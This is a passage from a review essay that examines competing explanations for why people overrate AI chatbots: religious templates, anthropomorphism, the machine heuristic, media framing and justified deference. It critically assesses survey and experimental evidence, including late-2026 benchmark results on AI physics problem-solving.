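The pattern matches what Spatola and Urbanska predicted, and the way people use rating scales does not easily explain it. But it may be too neat, because the artificial primes helped people recognise religious words exactly as much as the divine primes did, and a word for a god should bring "sanctuary" to mind more readily than a word for a robot does. The study had 49 participants, and the standard errors on the two fastest averages were about 29 milliseconds, so the true effect of the artificial primes could be much smaller than 59 milliseconds.

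The printed statistics also contain an error. The key test is whether the advantage for religious words depended on the prime. Spatola and Urbanska report an *F* statistic of 5.12 for this, with 3 and 46 degrees of freedom, and a *p* value of 0.044. (The *p* value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the primes made no difference.) But an *F* of 5.12 would give a *p* value of about 0.004. Their reported effect size, a partial eta squared of 0.16, helps to show which number is wrong:

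*F* = (0.16 / 0.84) × (46 / 3) ≈ 2.9

An *F* of 2.9 gives a *p* value of about 0.044, so the *F* is probably the misprint. If so, the result is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. A more focused comparison, of the divine and artificial primes together against the other two, gave a stronger result (*p* = 0.005). The data are public, so anyone could repeat the analysis to find the correct figure, but a new and much larger sample would be more useful.

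Spatola and Urbanska describe the link as implicit, meaning that it does not depend on deliberate thought. But each prime appeared for a quarter of a second, which is long enough for most people to read a short word and much longer than experimenters usually allow when they want a prime to go unnoticed. Each word also appeared four times, once with each prime, so participants had plenty of opportunity to notice the religious theme.

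If a larger study found the same effect, it would show that people associate AI with religion, but that wouldn't be enough to establish the divine-template account. The word "bread" speeds up recognition of "butter" because the two often occur together, not because people use their idea of butter to understand bread. Films and newspapers have put AI and gods together for decades, in stories about all-powerful computers and warnings about scientists playing God. This could lead people to associate the words even if they have never drawn a conclusion about AI from their beliefs about gods.

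Spatola and Urbanska offer an alternative, based on the idea that people sort others by how similar they are to themselves. People may group gods and machines together because both are "not like me". On this view, mixed hopes and fears about AI do not come from religion, because people might have them about anything powerful and unfamiliar. This explains the survey results better than the word-task results, since being unlike humans does not obviously connect a robot with a sanctuary. Researchers could test the idea by adding things that are not human, divine or artificial, such as extraterrestrials, viruses and corporations. If those turned out to be as close to gods as AI is, the link between gods and machines would not be special.

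They also expect the overlap to disappear among experts, who don't need to borrow a concept, and to be stronger in Japan, where religious traditions allow spirits to live in objects. Their data don't test either prediction, because all their survey participants rated their own knowledge of AI and robots as low and both samples were French. Studying experts would be an especially good test, because the "not like me" explanation gives no reason for the overlap to disappear among them, since an AI is no more human to an engineer than to anyone else.

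### Beyond the laws of nature

People often turn to gods for practical help, for example when they are ill or short of money. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI can displace religion in this role because people see AI as having abilities that border on the supernatural. Most of the paper tracks changes in religious belief across countries, American cities and workplaces, but two of its studies address how people imagine AI.

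The larger one is an experiment with about 1,400 people (the paper gives both 1,400 and 1,371), which combined a pilot with a preregistered replication. Participants read three short descriptions of advances in either AI or science. The AI group read about ChatGPT, AI-generated X-rays and connected devices in farming. The science group read about a brain area involved in sign language, a link between vitamin D and skin cancer, and photosynthesis. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each advance was an example of discovering or applying laws of nature. The AI advances scored 1.56 points lower, although participants found them about as impressive as the science advances.

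With a sample of this size, the difference is certainly real, but it doesn't show that people think AI can break or escape the laws of nature. ChatGPT is a product, while photosynthesis is a natural process. A dishwasher or a tax form would presumably also score lower than photosynthesis, and that wouldn't mean people consider either one supernatural. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that being associated with laws of nature is different from being constrained by them. They chose the indirect wording because asking whether AI is like God might have influenced the answers to their main question, about religious conviction.

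Participants rated whether the reading strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. The AI group scored 0.71 points lower overall, and 1.05 points lower among religious participants. The ratings of laws of nature statistically accounted for the difference. But no group read about an unrelated topic, so it is unclear whether reading about AI weakened people's conviction or reading about the wonders of nature strengthened it. The nature reading may have strengthened it because many believers regard photosynthesis as God's work, which few would say of ChatGPT.

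The other study involved 76 business executives who attended a day-long seminar on AI. Afterwards they were more inclined to believe that automation lets humans "break" laws of nature, gives them "superhuman" abilities and allows them to do things they have never been able to do before. The last of these is true, and a day of hearing what AI can do would naturally leave people more impressed by it. More importantly, all three statements are about humans. An executive who agrees with them thinks that people have become more like gods by using a powerful tool. That might produce overconfidence, but it is a different mistake from treating the tool as an all-knowing adviser. The highly religious executives also came to see prayer and attending services as less important at work.

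Even if Jackson and colleagues are right that AI displaces religion, it doesn't follow that people think of AI as a god. Irrigation, for example, can replace prayers for rain without people thinking of it as a god.

### Where AI falls on the map of minds

To support their view of AI, Jackson and colleagues write that people credit Google with more agency than anything except the Christian God. This would be striking evidence if it came from a survey, but the source they cite is *The Mind Club*, a popular book by the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Kurt Gray. According to Lifeclub's *The Mind Club Summary and Review*, the book classes God and Google as "thinking doers", which have tremendous agency but seem unable to feel. The summary mentions no ratings of Google. The 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues can't be the basis for the comparison, because it didn't include Google.

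The claim also fits poorly with that survey, in which respondents rated God's agency no higher than their own. God stood out for combining high agency with little feeling, but other minds are seen that way too. Lifeclub gives the chief executives of big corporations as a prime example of thinking doers. Google is a large company, so someone who sees it as powerful and unfeeling might be thinking of a large company just as easily as a god.

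More recent ratings suggest that people see AI as having far less agency than God. In a survey of 26 entities by Ladak and colleagues, all 14 AI systems scored between 22 and 39 out of 100 on agency, compared with 94 for an adult human and 4 for a rock. Cicero, which plays the strategy game Diplomacy, scored highest. ChatGPT scored somewhat lower, and every system scored below an ant. On experience, the AI systems ranged from 5 for a robot vacuum cleaner to 17 for a robot puppy, compared with 97 for an adult human. Ladak and colleagues did not ask about God, so there is no direct comparison. But AI seems to resemble God only in that it is seen as lacking feeling, which is also true of rocks. Participants also held ChatGPT about as morally responsible as a cat, which differs from how people usually describe a god.

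These numbers should not be taken too literally. In the 2007 survey, the robot Kismet ranked between a chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency. People probably don't think that an early social robot was better at planning than a chimpanzee while ChatGPT is worse than an ant, so the ratings must depend heavily on the questions and on what else is being rated. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) places the comparison with a rock at one end of a range of views about chatbots' capacity for emotion, and notes that people's stated views of a machine's mind can differ from their implicit ones. AI systems have also become much more capable since Ladak and colleagues published their survey in early 2025.

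Ladak and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Jacobs and others in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing just three short prompts and its replies. This result seems to count against the idea that people credit AI with a mind mainly because they are unfamiliar with it. However, people may need to learn how a chatbot works, not just see what it can do, before they become less inclined to borrow from other concepts.

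### Religious language online

People talk about AI in religious terms. In "Blessed by the Algorithm" (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler studied theistic ideas about AI in online discussion. Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts and Prayers*, take her title phrase to express a belief that algorithms' outputs carry divine authority. Some people may mean it that way, but a musician whose song suddenly reaches a million listeners can say the algorithm blessed her and mean only that she got lucky, just as people say they were blessed with good weather.

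Cheres and colleagues studied such language on Reddit. They use "GPTheology" to mean the perception of ChatGPT and similar systems as divine or as oracles. They collected 2,051 posts and comments from six forums, on subjects from futurism to Christianity, and had a language model extract the "religious or spiritual points" from each text. They then grouped the resulting 7,857 short statements into 29 broad themes. AI was a saviour that would grant immortality by preserving people's minds in some themes, and the Antichrist in others. Some users claimed that God or Satan speaks through ChatGPT, which makes the chatbot a messenger rather than a god.

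The study shows what forms this language takes, but not how common it is, because Cheres and colleagues found the texts by searching for phrases such as "worship AI" and "AI god". They regard users' own religious language as confirmation that they had not imposed the idea of GPTheology from outside, but their search phrases made finding such language almost certain. The phrases "I talk to ChatGPT every day" and "I ask AI for life advice" counted towards the theme of prayer and ritual, but neither is religious, since someone could say the same about a sister. The language model's instructions add to the problem, because a model told to look for spiritual points will tend to find them in ordinary remarks.

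Many of the examples are jokes, as Cheres and colleagues partly recognise. One user stays polite to chatbots so that "when the AI revolution comes, it will spare me". Another, perhaps ironically, declared themselves ready to die for "the AI Goddess". A third warned that other people had begun to see ChatGPT as the solution to all their problems. This complaint about excessive faith in AI is no evidence that the writer shares that faith. Cheres and colleagues also draw their own parallels, comparing a prompt to a prayer and prompt engineering to a ritual. These comparisons are suggestive, but they may not have occurred to the users.

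Calling ChatGPT an oracle is only funny if the audience sees the resemblance, so such jokes show that the comparison comes easily to people. But people can see a resemblance without acting on it. A gardener who calls a reference book her bible does not think God wrote it, and she will still correct a wrong planting date. To learn whether the religious language means more than this, researchers would have to test whether people who use it also behave differently, for example by accepting more wrong answers or expecting a chatbot to know things they have not told it.

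Some people sincerely think of AI in religious terms, including some who come to hold spiritual beliefs about a chatbot during long conversations. In 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church, Way of the Future, to promote "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". The church was short-lived and marginal. It also worshipped a future superintelligence, so it is weak evidence of how people regard the systems they use today.

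### Why nobody worships Google

The oracle argument assumes that people will treat something with enough godlike features somewhat like a god. Researchers have tried to identify which features matter by asking why nobody worships Mickey Mouse. In 2008 Barrett proposed five conditions that should together be enough for people to believe in a being and commit themselves to it. He used them to explain why Santa Claus is not a god. Santa knows whether children have behaved but little else of importance, and he acts on only one night a year.

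*Google is the new Mickey Mouse*, a philosophy paper from 2024, applies the same conditions to Google:

| Barrett's condition | How Google is supposed to meet it |
|---|---|
| It breaks a few ordinary expectations but not many | It answers like a knowledgeable friend, but has no body, is always on and never forgets |
| People think of it as acting on purpose | It personalises search results without being asked |
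| It has information that matters to people's survival and social lives | It can identify a venomous spider or predict how many people will vote |
| It acts in the world in ways people can detect | It removes thousands of suspicious websites from its results every day, which can ruin small businesses |
| It motivates behaviour that strengthens belief in it | People routinely look up their symptoms, and each useful answer makes them rely on it more |

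In the paper's most dramatic example of Google acting in the world, Google Maps misplaced the border between Nicaragua and Costa Rica in 2010. A Nicaraguan commander relied on the map and led his troops into Costa Rican territory, and the two countries came close to war. The paper extends the same reasoning to ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa. Yet nobody believes that Google is a god, and even the "Reformed Church of Google" describes itself as a parody.

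Will Gervais and Joseph Henrich had already pointed out a similar problem in 2010. Zeus meets all five conditions and once had many worshippers, but has none now. They concluded that the content of an idea is not enough and that people also have to learn commitment to a god from those around them. *Google is the new Mickey Mouse* counters that Google meets this requirement too, because our culture teaches us to use it. This reply seems too quick, because people learn from others to *use* Google as they learn to use a telephone directory, whereas Gervais and Henrich meant that people learn to believe in a god by seeing others commit themselves to it.

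Other entries in the table are open to similar doubts. Everyone already believes Google exists, so looking up symptoms can't strengthen that belief the way prayer is supposed to strengthen belief in a god. It strengthens people's confidence that searching works, as repeated success does with any tool. "Google" also refers to both a search engine and a company. The search engine is bodiless and always on, but the company decides to remove websites, and it has offices and employees. If people blame the company for acting on purpose and consult the search engine for information, neither meets all five conditions.

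Barrett's conditions may also be too loose. *Google is the new Mickey Mouse* suggests adding that people do not regard a god as a human creation, and that they credit it with virtues such as wisdom as well as with information. These additions would exclude Google, but also chatbots, at least for anyone who knows that a company built them. The paper also considers replacing strict conditions with a set of typical traits, of which a thing can have more or fewer. ChatGPT could then be somewhat godlike without being a god.

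A defender of the divine template can accept this and argue that people might borrow one or two assumptions from their concept of gods, such as that a bodiless mind that knows so much must also be wise, without ever thinking of praying to a chatbot. This is a reasonable reply, so the absence of worshippers does not refute the account. But a list of godlike features can't support it, because Google has had most of those features for years and people seem to treat it as a search engine. Comparing people whose ideas about gods differ would be a better test, but neither the French studies nor those of Jackson and colleagues did this.

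## The case that ordinary habits of judging people and machines are enough

People could overrate a chatbot without drawing on their ideas about gods. They might treat it like a knowledgeable person, apply what they already believe about computers, or accept what companies, critics and journalists say about AI. If these habits explain why some people credit AI with near-total knowledge or reliable goodwill, the divine-template account has little left to explain. Researchers have tested these habits more thoroughly than the divine template, although the studies more often measure perceived feelings and general trust than beliefs about how much AI knows.

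### Seeing a person in the text

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three causes of anthropomorphism to explain why people humanise things on some occasions and not others.

- People know far more about humans than about anything else that acts, so this knowledge comes to mind first when something unfamiliar needs explaining. The theory calls this "elicited agent knowledge".
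- People want to understand and predict the things they deal with ("effectance motivation"). Someone whose chatbot suddenly refuses a request can make sense of this by supposing that the topic makes it nervous.
- People want company ("sociality motivation"), and those who lack it are more likely to find it in things that are not human.

The divine-template account closely resembles the idea of elicited knowledge, with gods in place of humans. The two differ mainly over which concept comes to mind when someone uses a chatbot. The concept of a person has an obvious advantage because almost everyone has talked with other people every day since childhood, and a chatbot's prompt written replies are more like those conversations than like most people's experience of gods.

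Until recently, only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so fluent text strongly suggests a person. Freire and colleagues call this impression "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and think it can persist in users who know they are talking to a computer. The classic case is ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that mostly turned users' statements back into questions. Some users still read understanding and empathy into it. ELIZA had almost no information about the world, so conversation alone was enough to suggest a mind to them, though not an all-knowing one.

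The evidence on loneliness is weaker. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008) describes three studies in which lonelier people humanised gadgets and animals more and believed more strongly in religious agents such as God. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated the correlational part as a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data, and found insufficient evidence for the link. In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that loneliness predicted how much feeling people attributed to language models, though this depended on how much they had used the models before. Loneliness did not predict how much agency they attributed. A need for company might therefore help explain why someone thinks a chatbot cares about them, but probably not why they think it knows everything.

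### How much mind people see in chatbots

In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents whether ChatGPT could be conscious. The University of Waterloo reported that two-thirds thought it had some degree of consciousness. That figure may overstate how readily people believe in AI consciousness, because participants answered on a scale from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100, and the researchers counted every answer above 1 as some consciousness. Someone who chose 3 may just have been reluctant to rule it out. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, the researchers also acknowledged that non-experts don't understand consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would.

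*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a second study, which used the same scale about a year later. Of the 410 Americans surveyed, 57% chose a number above 1, but the median answer was 6. Participants also rated ChatGPT on ten capacities related to intelligence, including knowing, memory and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

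An average of 59 is not evidence that most people think ChatGPT is all-knowing, although low ratings for planning or choosing could be offsetting higher ones for knowing. Individual averages varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 points, so some participants must have rated ChatGPT near the top of the scale. This minority could matter a great deal for oversight, but Colombatto and colleagues did not examine it separately. They did find that people who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent accepted more of its advice, while those who thought it more conscious did not.

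How people rank ChatGPT against humans and animals varies between studies. Participants in the survey by Ladak and colleagues rated it below an ant on agency. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), a conference poster on a study of 529 people, reports that participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, but below adults. The difference probably depends partly on what each study asked, since a person can consistently believe that ChatGPT solves problems better than a dog and has less self-control than an ant.

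People perceive more mind in ChatGPT after briefly reading its replies, and the same effect occurs with other systems. In *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) studied it in four experiments with systems including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. One of the researchers explains in QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026) that reading selected examples sometimes had a larger effect than chatting with the system. Many of the people who chatted asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, whereas the selected examples included humour and creative writing.

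This is a problem for the oracle argument. A chatbot is most like an oracle when it answers factual questions, but those conversations seem to have suggested a mind less than jokes and stories did. Similarly, in an earlier survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, a model's reflections on itself and expressions of emotion affected how conscious it seemed more than its apparent knowledge did. People recognise other people by these same signs. However, both studies measured how much mind people saw, and someone can regard an encyclopedia as complete without thinking it has a mind.

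Exposure to language models also affects how people see themselves. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked participants to rate their own capacities to act and feel before and after reading a model's responses. Participants rated themselves higher afterward and saw these capacities as less uniquely human. If the model had seemed vastly superior, they might have rated their own minds lower. They were evidently making a comparison with humans, although the questions may have encouraged this.

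### What humanlike design does to trust

If people overrate chatbots because they treat them as persons, they should overrate a chatbot more when it is more humanlike. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) at Google Research tested this in two studies with 3,500 people, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. In one, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as humanlike, 90% as intelligent and 75% as conscious. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the median of 6 out of 100 in the American study. The countries differed, but so did the scales, and ticking the fourth of five boxes is easier than choosing 75 out of 100.

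Participants also described in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well it understood their point of view, and 22.5% its speed. Only 9% mentioned intelligence, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. These answers fit the anthropomorphism account well, but because the question was about seeming human, anyone who felt they had been talking to an oracle had no particular reason to say so.

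The countries fell into two groups by how human-like participants found the chatbot. The average rating on a five-point scale was 3.98 in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Most countries in the higher group are more religious, but they also differ from the others in income, age and language, so this result is not clear evidence for the divine template. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recorded each participant's religion and its intensity, so a better test would be to use their data to compare more and less religious people within each country.

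The other study, with 2,400 people in six countries, varied the chatbot's design in two ways. One change gave it a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and an irregular response speed. The other made it warmer and more empathetic, with friendly follow-up questions. Participants saw one change, both or neither. With both, ratings of human-likeness rose by 0.39 points on the five-point scale, but ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not rise significantly.

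Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with a game that had real rewards. Participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, which could return some of them or keep them all. The most and least humanlike versions received almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations, and a further test ruled out a difference of more than 0.2. Participants did send more messages to the humanlike version (a difference of 0.25 standard deviations), so the design did affect their behaviour.

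Results for individual countries were less uniform. Humanlike design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while in Japan the version with the humanlike appearance but not the extra warmth lowered it. These findings are tentative, as the researchers say, because each version had only about 100 participants per country. Six countries, six outcomes and three versions also give 108 estimates, and about five of those would pass the usual test of significance even if the design had no effect.

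The overall result counts against the simplest version of the anthropomorphism account, in which a friendly manner makes people think a chatbot knows more, but not against every version. Even the least humanlike chatbot wrote fluent, relevant replies, so the study could not show the effect of fluency itself. A trust game also depends on whether people expect their partner to be fair, and a chat about food gives people no reason to check an answer.

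A better version of the account starts from what the chatbot writes. Suppose a user asks about tax, tomato blight and Tolstoy, and gets a confident, well-organised answer each time. A person who could do this would be remarkably learned, and it would be reasonable to trust them on a fourth subject. The user makes the same inference about the chatbot, but writing well about a subject is weaker evidence of knowledge in a chatbot than in a human, who usually has to understand the subject first. Someone who makes this inference often enough could come to believe that a chatbot knows practically everything. No experiment covered here has tested this account directly.

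### What people expect of machines

People had opinions about computers long before chatbots. In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar named the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more reliable than people. The heuristic saves people from assessing each machine separately, and a robotic voice or a label such as "automated" can be enough to trigger it.

Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, asked 160 people to make an airline reservation with either a human or a machine agent. Participants were more willing to give their credit card information to the machine. The difference came from people who already believed strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy, and these people were no more willing than others to give the information to a human. To trust a booking system in this way, people only need to think that it has no desire to steal or gossip.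 People may therefore trust an AI because they think it has no intentions, which is very different from believing it is a benevolent god.

A stronger form of the belief is that automation hardly ever fails. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments in which nearly 275 students judged whether a picture contained a camouflaged soldier. The students could use advice from an automated aid or from another person. They spoke more favourably of the automated aid, but were more likely to ignore it when they should have used it. Dzindolet and colleagues explained the discrepancy by a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect machines to perform almost without error, so any errors stand out.

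This expectation resembles a belief in omniscience but is much narrower. Someone can expect a calculator to be right every time without imagining that it knows anything except arithmetic. The expectation can still mislead people about language models, which run on computers but are less reliable than calculators. A user who has never seen a spreadsheet add up a column wrongly may assume that a chatbot's dates and page references are equally dependable. That user would be crediting the chatbot with too much knowledge because of decades of experience with reliable machines.

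In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people prefer advice from algorithms even when it is no better. In one of their experiments, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then could change their guess. The advice was the same for everyone, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers calculated how far participants moved towards the advice:

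weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A participant who first guesses 150 pounds, receives the advice 170 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 10/20, or 0.5. Participants gave more weight to advice from the "algorithm". They did the same when forecasting how popular songs would be and how attractive one person would find another. The last result suggests that the preference for algorithms is not confined to technical questions, which may help explain why people bring personal decisions to a chatbot.

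The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. These experiments show that many people rate an algorithm above another person, which is often sensible, but not that they think it is infallible. A participant who moves halfway towards the advice still gives their own guess and the advice equal weight.

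*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) mentions research that found the opposite preference, a general aversion to algorithmic decisions. It also mentions an earlier finding that people are wary of "AI" as a general idea but find automated decisions more trustworthy in specific uses, such as public health. If these findings hold, the machine heuristic depends on the task and on the words researchers use. It is a plausible explanation of why people trust a chatbot with a fact or a forecast, but a less plausible one of why Micky Small believed ChatGPT knew about her past lives, since few people think computers are especially accurate on that subject.

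### What people hear about AI

Many people get their ideas about AI from adverts, news stories and warnings as well as from using it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tested how much such messages affect those ideas. They randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The "machine" video explained how a model predicts the next word, the "tool" video described uses such as summarising text, and the "companion" video presented models as social partners able to connect with people. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

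The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and for emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62. It did not change ratings of bodily capacities such as feeling tired. The overall effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what the video said. But these viewers did not trust the models more. Stated trust was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lower after the companion video (4.31).

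Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering each question, participants saw a response from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its responses contradicted themselves. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75.5% of the time. The group averages ranged from 74.4% (tool) to 76.6% (companion) and did not differ significantly.

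That 75.5% is lower reliance than it appears. Because Theta was right half of the time, people who ignored it completely would still have agreed with it on about 50% of the questions, however much they knew. If participants followed Theta on a share *f* of the questions and ignored it on the rest, then

*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.5 = 0.755

which gives *f* ≈ 0.51. On this simple model, they followed Theta about half of the time.

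When Theta contradicted itself, viewers of the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all participants. When Theta was consistent, they agreed 87% of the time. A short explanation of how models work seems to have made people slightly more alert to contradictions, which is useful but limited, because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself.

None of the videos presented a model as all-knowing, so the experiment shows that a message can make AI seem more like a person, but not whether one can make it seem like a god. Stone, however, found that news stories using humanlike or computational metaphors didn't change how much mind people attributed to language models. A single news story may be too weak, or too familiar, to change people's views.

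Information about one of an AI's capacities can nevertheless change how people judge another. Pauketat and colleagues gave 2,702 participants written descriptions of an AI as autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. People who read that it was sentient also judged it to be more autonomous, while reading that it was autonomous had a weaker effect on judgments of sentience. The divine-template account proposes this kind of gap-filling, but here it occurred without any mention of gods.

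People who make AI sound magical may benefit from doing so. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) analysed how researchers and commentators talk about deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. They use "enchanted determinism" to describe the combined claim that a system predicts or classifies with superhuman accuracy and that nobody can explain how. The sociologist Max Weber had argued that science and calculation "disenchant" the world by making it seem that people can in principle explain everything, yet people describe the results of deep learning, which is a form of calculation, as magic.

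Campolo and Crawford's examples include game-playing systems and attempts to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Someone who believes the software detects hidden truths in a face is unlikely to ask whether the photographs differed in make-up or camera angle. Campolo and Crawford argue that this enchantment shields a system's makers from accountability. The system's accuracy becomes a reason to use it, its mystery excuses the makers from explaining it, and attention moves away from the people who chose the data and categories.

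This is a plausible account of why such talk is convenient, but it is based on what people write and doesn't measure what readers come to believe. Critics can contribute to the same impression, since a warning that AI will soon outwit everyone, which may be right, also portrays it as superhuman. If talk of magic works because it makes audiences think of magical or divine powers, then religious ideas are still part of the explanation, and the message is how they reach the audience. To settle this, researchers would have to compare messages that make the same claim about a system's accuracy with and without the language of mystery.

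Surveys show that many users think highly of language models, but not how they formed that opinion. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports a nationally representative January 2025 survey by Elon University of 500 Americans who use such models. Of these users, 49% thought the models were smarter than themselves, including 26% who thought them "a lot smarter". Another 18% thought the models were about as smart, 19% thought them less smart, and 14% did not know. The margin of error was 5.1 percentage points.

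The 49% figure does not by itself show exaggerated belief, because the question compared the model with the user. Many users would be right to say that a model knows more history or writes better code than they do, and models have improved considerably since the survey. Users can also believe that a model is smarter than they are without believing that it knows everything, as most people do with their doctor in matters of health. Some other answers in the same survey suggest little reverence for models. Of the users surveyed, 23% said they had made a significant mistake or a bad decision by relying on information from a model, and only 39% said that the model they used most showed a capacity to think and reason at least some of the time.

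### What each account predicts

Messages can spread any picture of AI, whether as a god, a friend or a precise machine, so they make no predictions of their own about the content of people's beliefs. The other accounts do:

| | Divine template | Anthropomorphism | Machine heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of knowledge | Very wide, including thoughts and deeds the user has never revealed, and widest on moral matters | That of a learned person, who knows what they have studied or been told | Wide and exact for facts and figures, doubtful for personal and moral matters |
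| Goodwill | Great power to help, usually with good intentions, but also power to harm | Depends on how warm and caring it seems | Neither good nor ill will, because a machine has no motives |
| Reaction to error | The user explains the error away or looks for a hidden meaning | The user excuses it, as they would a friend's mistake | Trust falls sharply, because machines should not make mistakes |
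| Religious and non-religious people | Views of AI vary with people's ideas about God, possibly among atheists too | No difference between people who are equally inclined to anthropomorphise | No difference between people with the same experience of technology |

Several of these predictions are the same whether people think of AI as a god or as a machine. The study by Colombatto and colleagues, for example, found high ratings for intelligence and low ones for feeling, which fits both accounts. These ratings do count against a simple version of anthropomorphism, in which people credit AI with a complete human mind.

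The machine heuristic is only the belief that machines are impartial, so it does not easily explain why people believe an AI has goodwill. A chatbot that sounds kind could remind a user of a loving God or of a good friend, and a user who forgives its mistakes might be thinking of either. A sharp loss of trust after a mistake would support the machine heuristic, although people also stop trusting a human expert who is wrong often enough.

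Even if religious people saw more mind in AI than non-religious people do, this would not show that their ideas about God were the cause. If loneliness makes people both more religious and more inclined to humanise things, as the 2008 studies suggested, religious people could see more mind in AI without using their idea of God. Beliefs about spirits could have a similar effect. Freire and colleagues describe research in which animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects can have spirits, affected how people interpreted scenes of humans with robots. These beliefs made it seem more plausible to East Asian participants that a robot thinks, and to Western participants that it has emotions. Researchers would therefore have to measure loneliness, animism and the general tendency to anthropomorphise before attributing the difference to people's ideas about God.

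A question about private knowledge would be a better test, but researchers would have to word it carefully. Many chatbots remember earlier conversations and many users suspect that companies track them, so someone thinking about their phone's location data could answer "yes" to "Does it know what you did yesterday?" Researchers could instead ask about a thought that the participant had as a child and never wrote down or mentioned to anyone, because neither a friend nor a database could have that information.

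## The case that deferring to AI is often justified

People may also defer to AI because it is often right. If so, much of their high regard for it is roughly what the evidence supports, and we don't need religion or bias to explain it. This explanation has become more plausible as AI has improved, and most surveys and experiments on how people see AI involved systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

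### What AI could do by late 2026

AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as web search, have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) gives two examples. One is the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. The other is a long-standing conjecture about percolation, a mathematical model of how liquid spreads through a porous material. Some of the people who prompted agents to solve mathematical problems had no formal expertise in mathematics.

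These proofs show great ability, but they are not the best argument for deference, because people can check a proof instead of trusting it. OpenAI published a version of the Navier–Stokes proof that a computer can check line by line. Most chatbot users get answers with no such guarantee, so a test of final answers is closer to their situation.

Chandra and colleagues ran such a test with 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. The best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 49 correctly with web access and 46 without, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. Because this was a single run of 50 problems, its true success rate on such questions with web access could plausibly be from about 90% to over 99%. The problems called for known methods rather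 than original ideas, but they covered so many specialities that no physicist could have attempted more than a fraction of them.

At first, Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. But when Chandra and colleagues consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer was right. A physicist who trusted her own solution over Astra's in those cases would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

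### Why mixing in your own judgment can hurt

The philosophical argument for deference starts from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) explains Raz's view that someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would act on your own reasons better by following their directives than by weighing those reasons yourself. The directive then "pre-empts" your reasons, meaning that it replaces them instead of being weighed alongside them. Raz thought the same about expert advice. If I don't let it replace my own assessment of the evidence, he wrote, "I do not benefit from it".

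The philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed this idea into a full theory of authority over belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. In a review of the same title, Baril notes that for Zagzebski even thermometers and GPS systems can be authorities. On this view, people can reasonably defer to an AI without believing it has a mind, let alone a godlike one.

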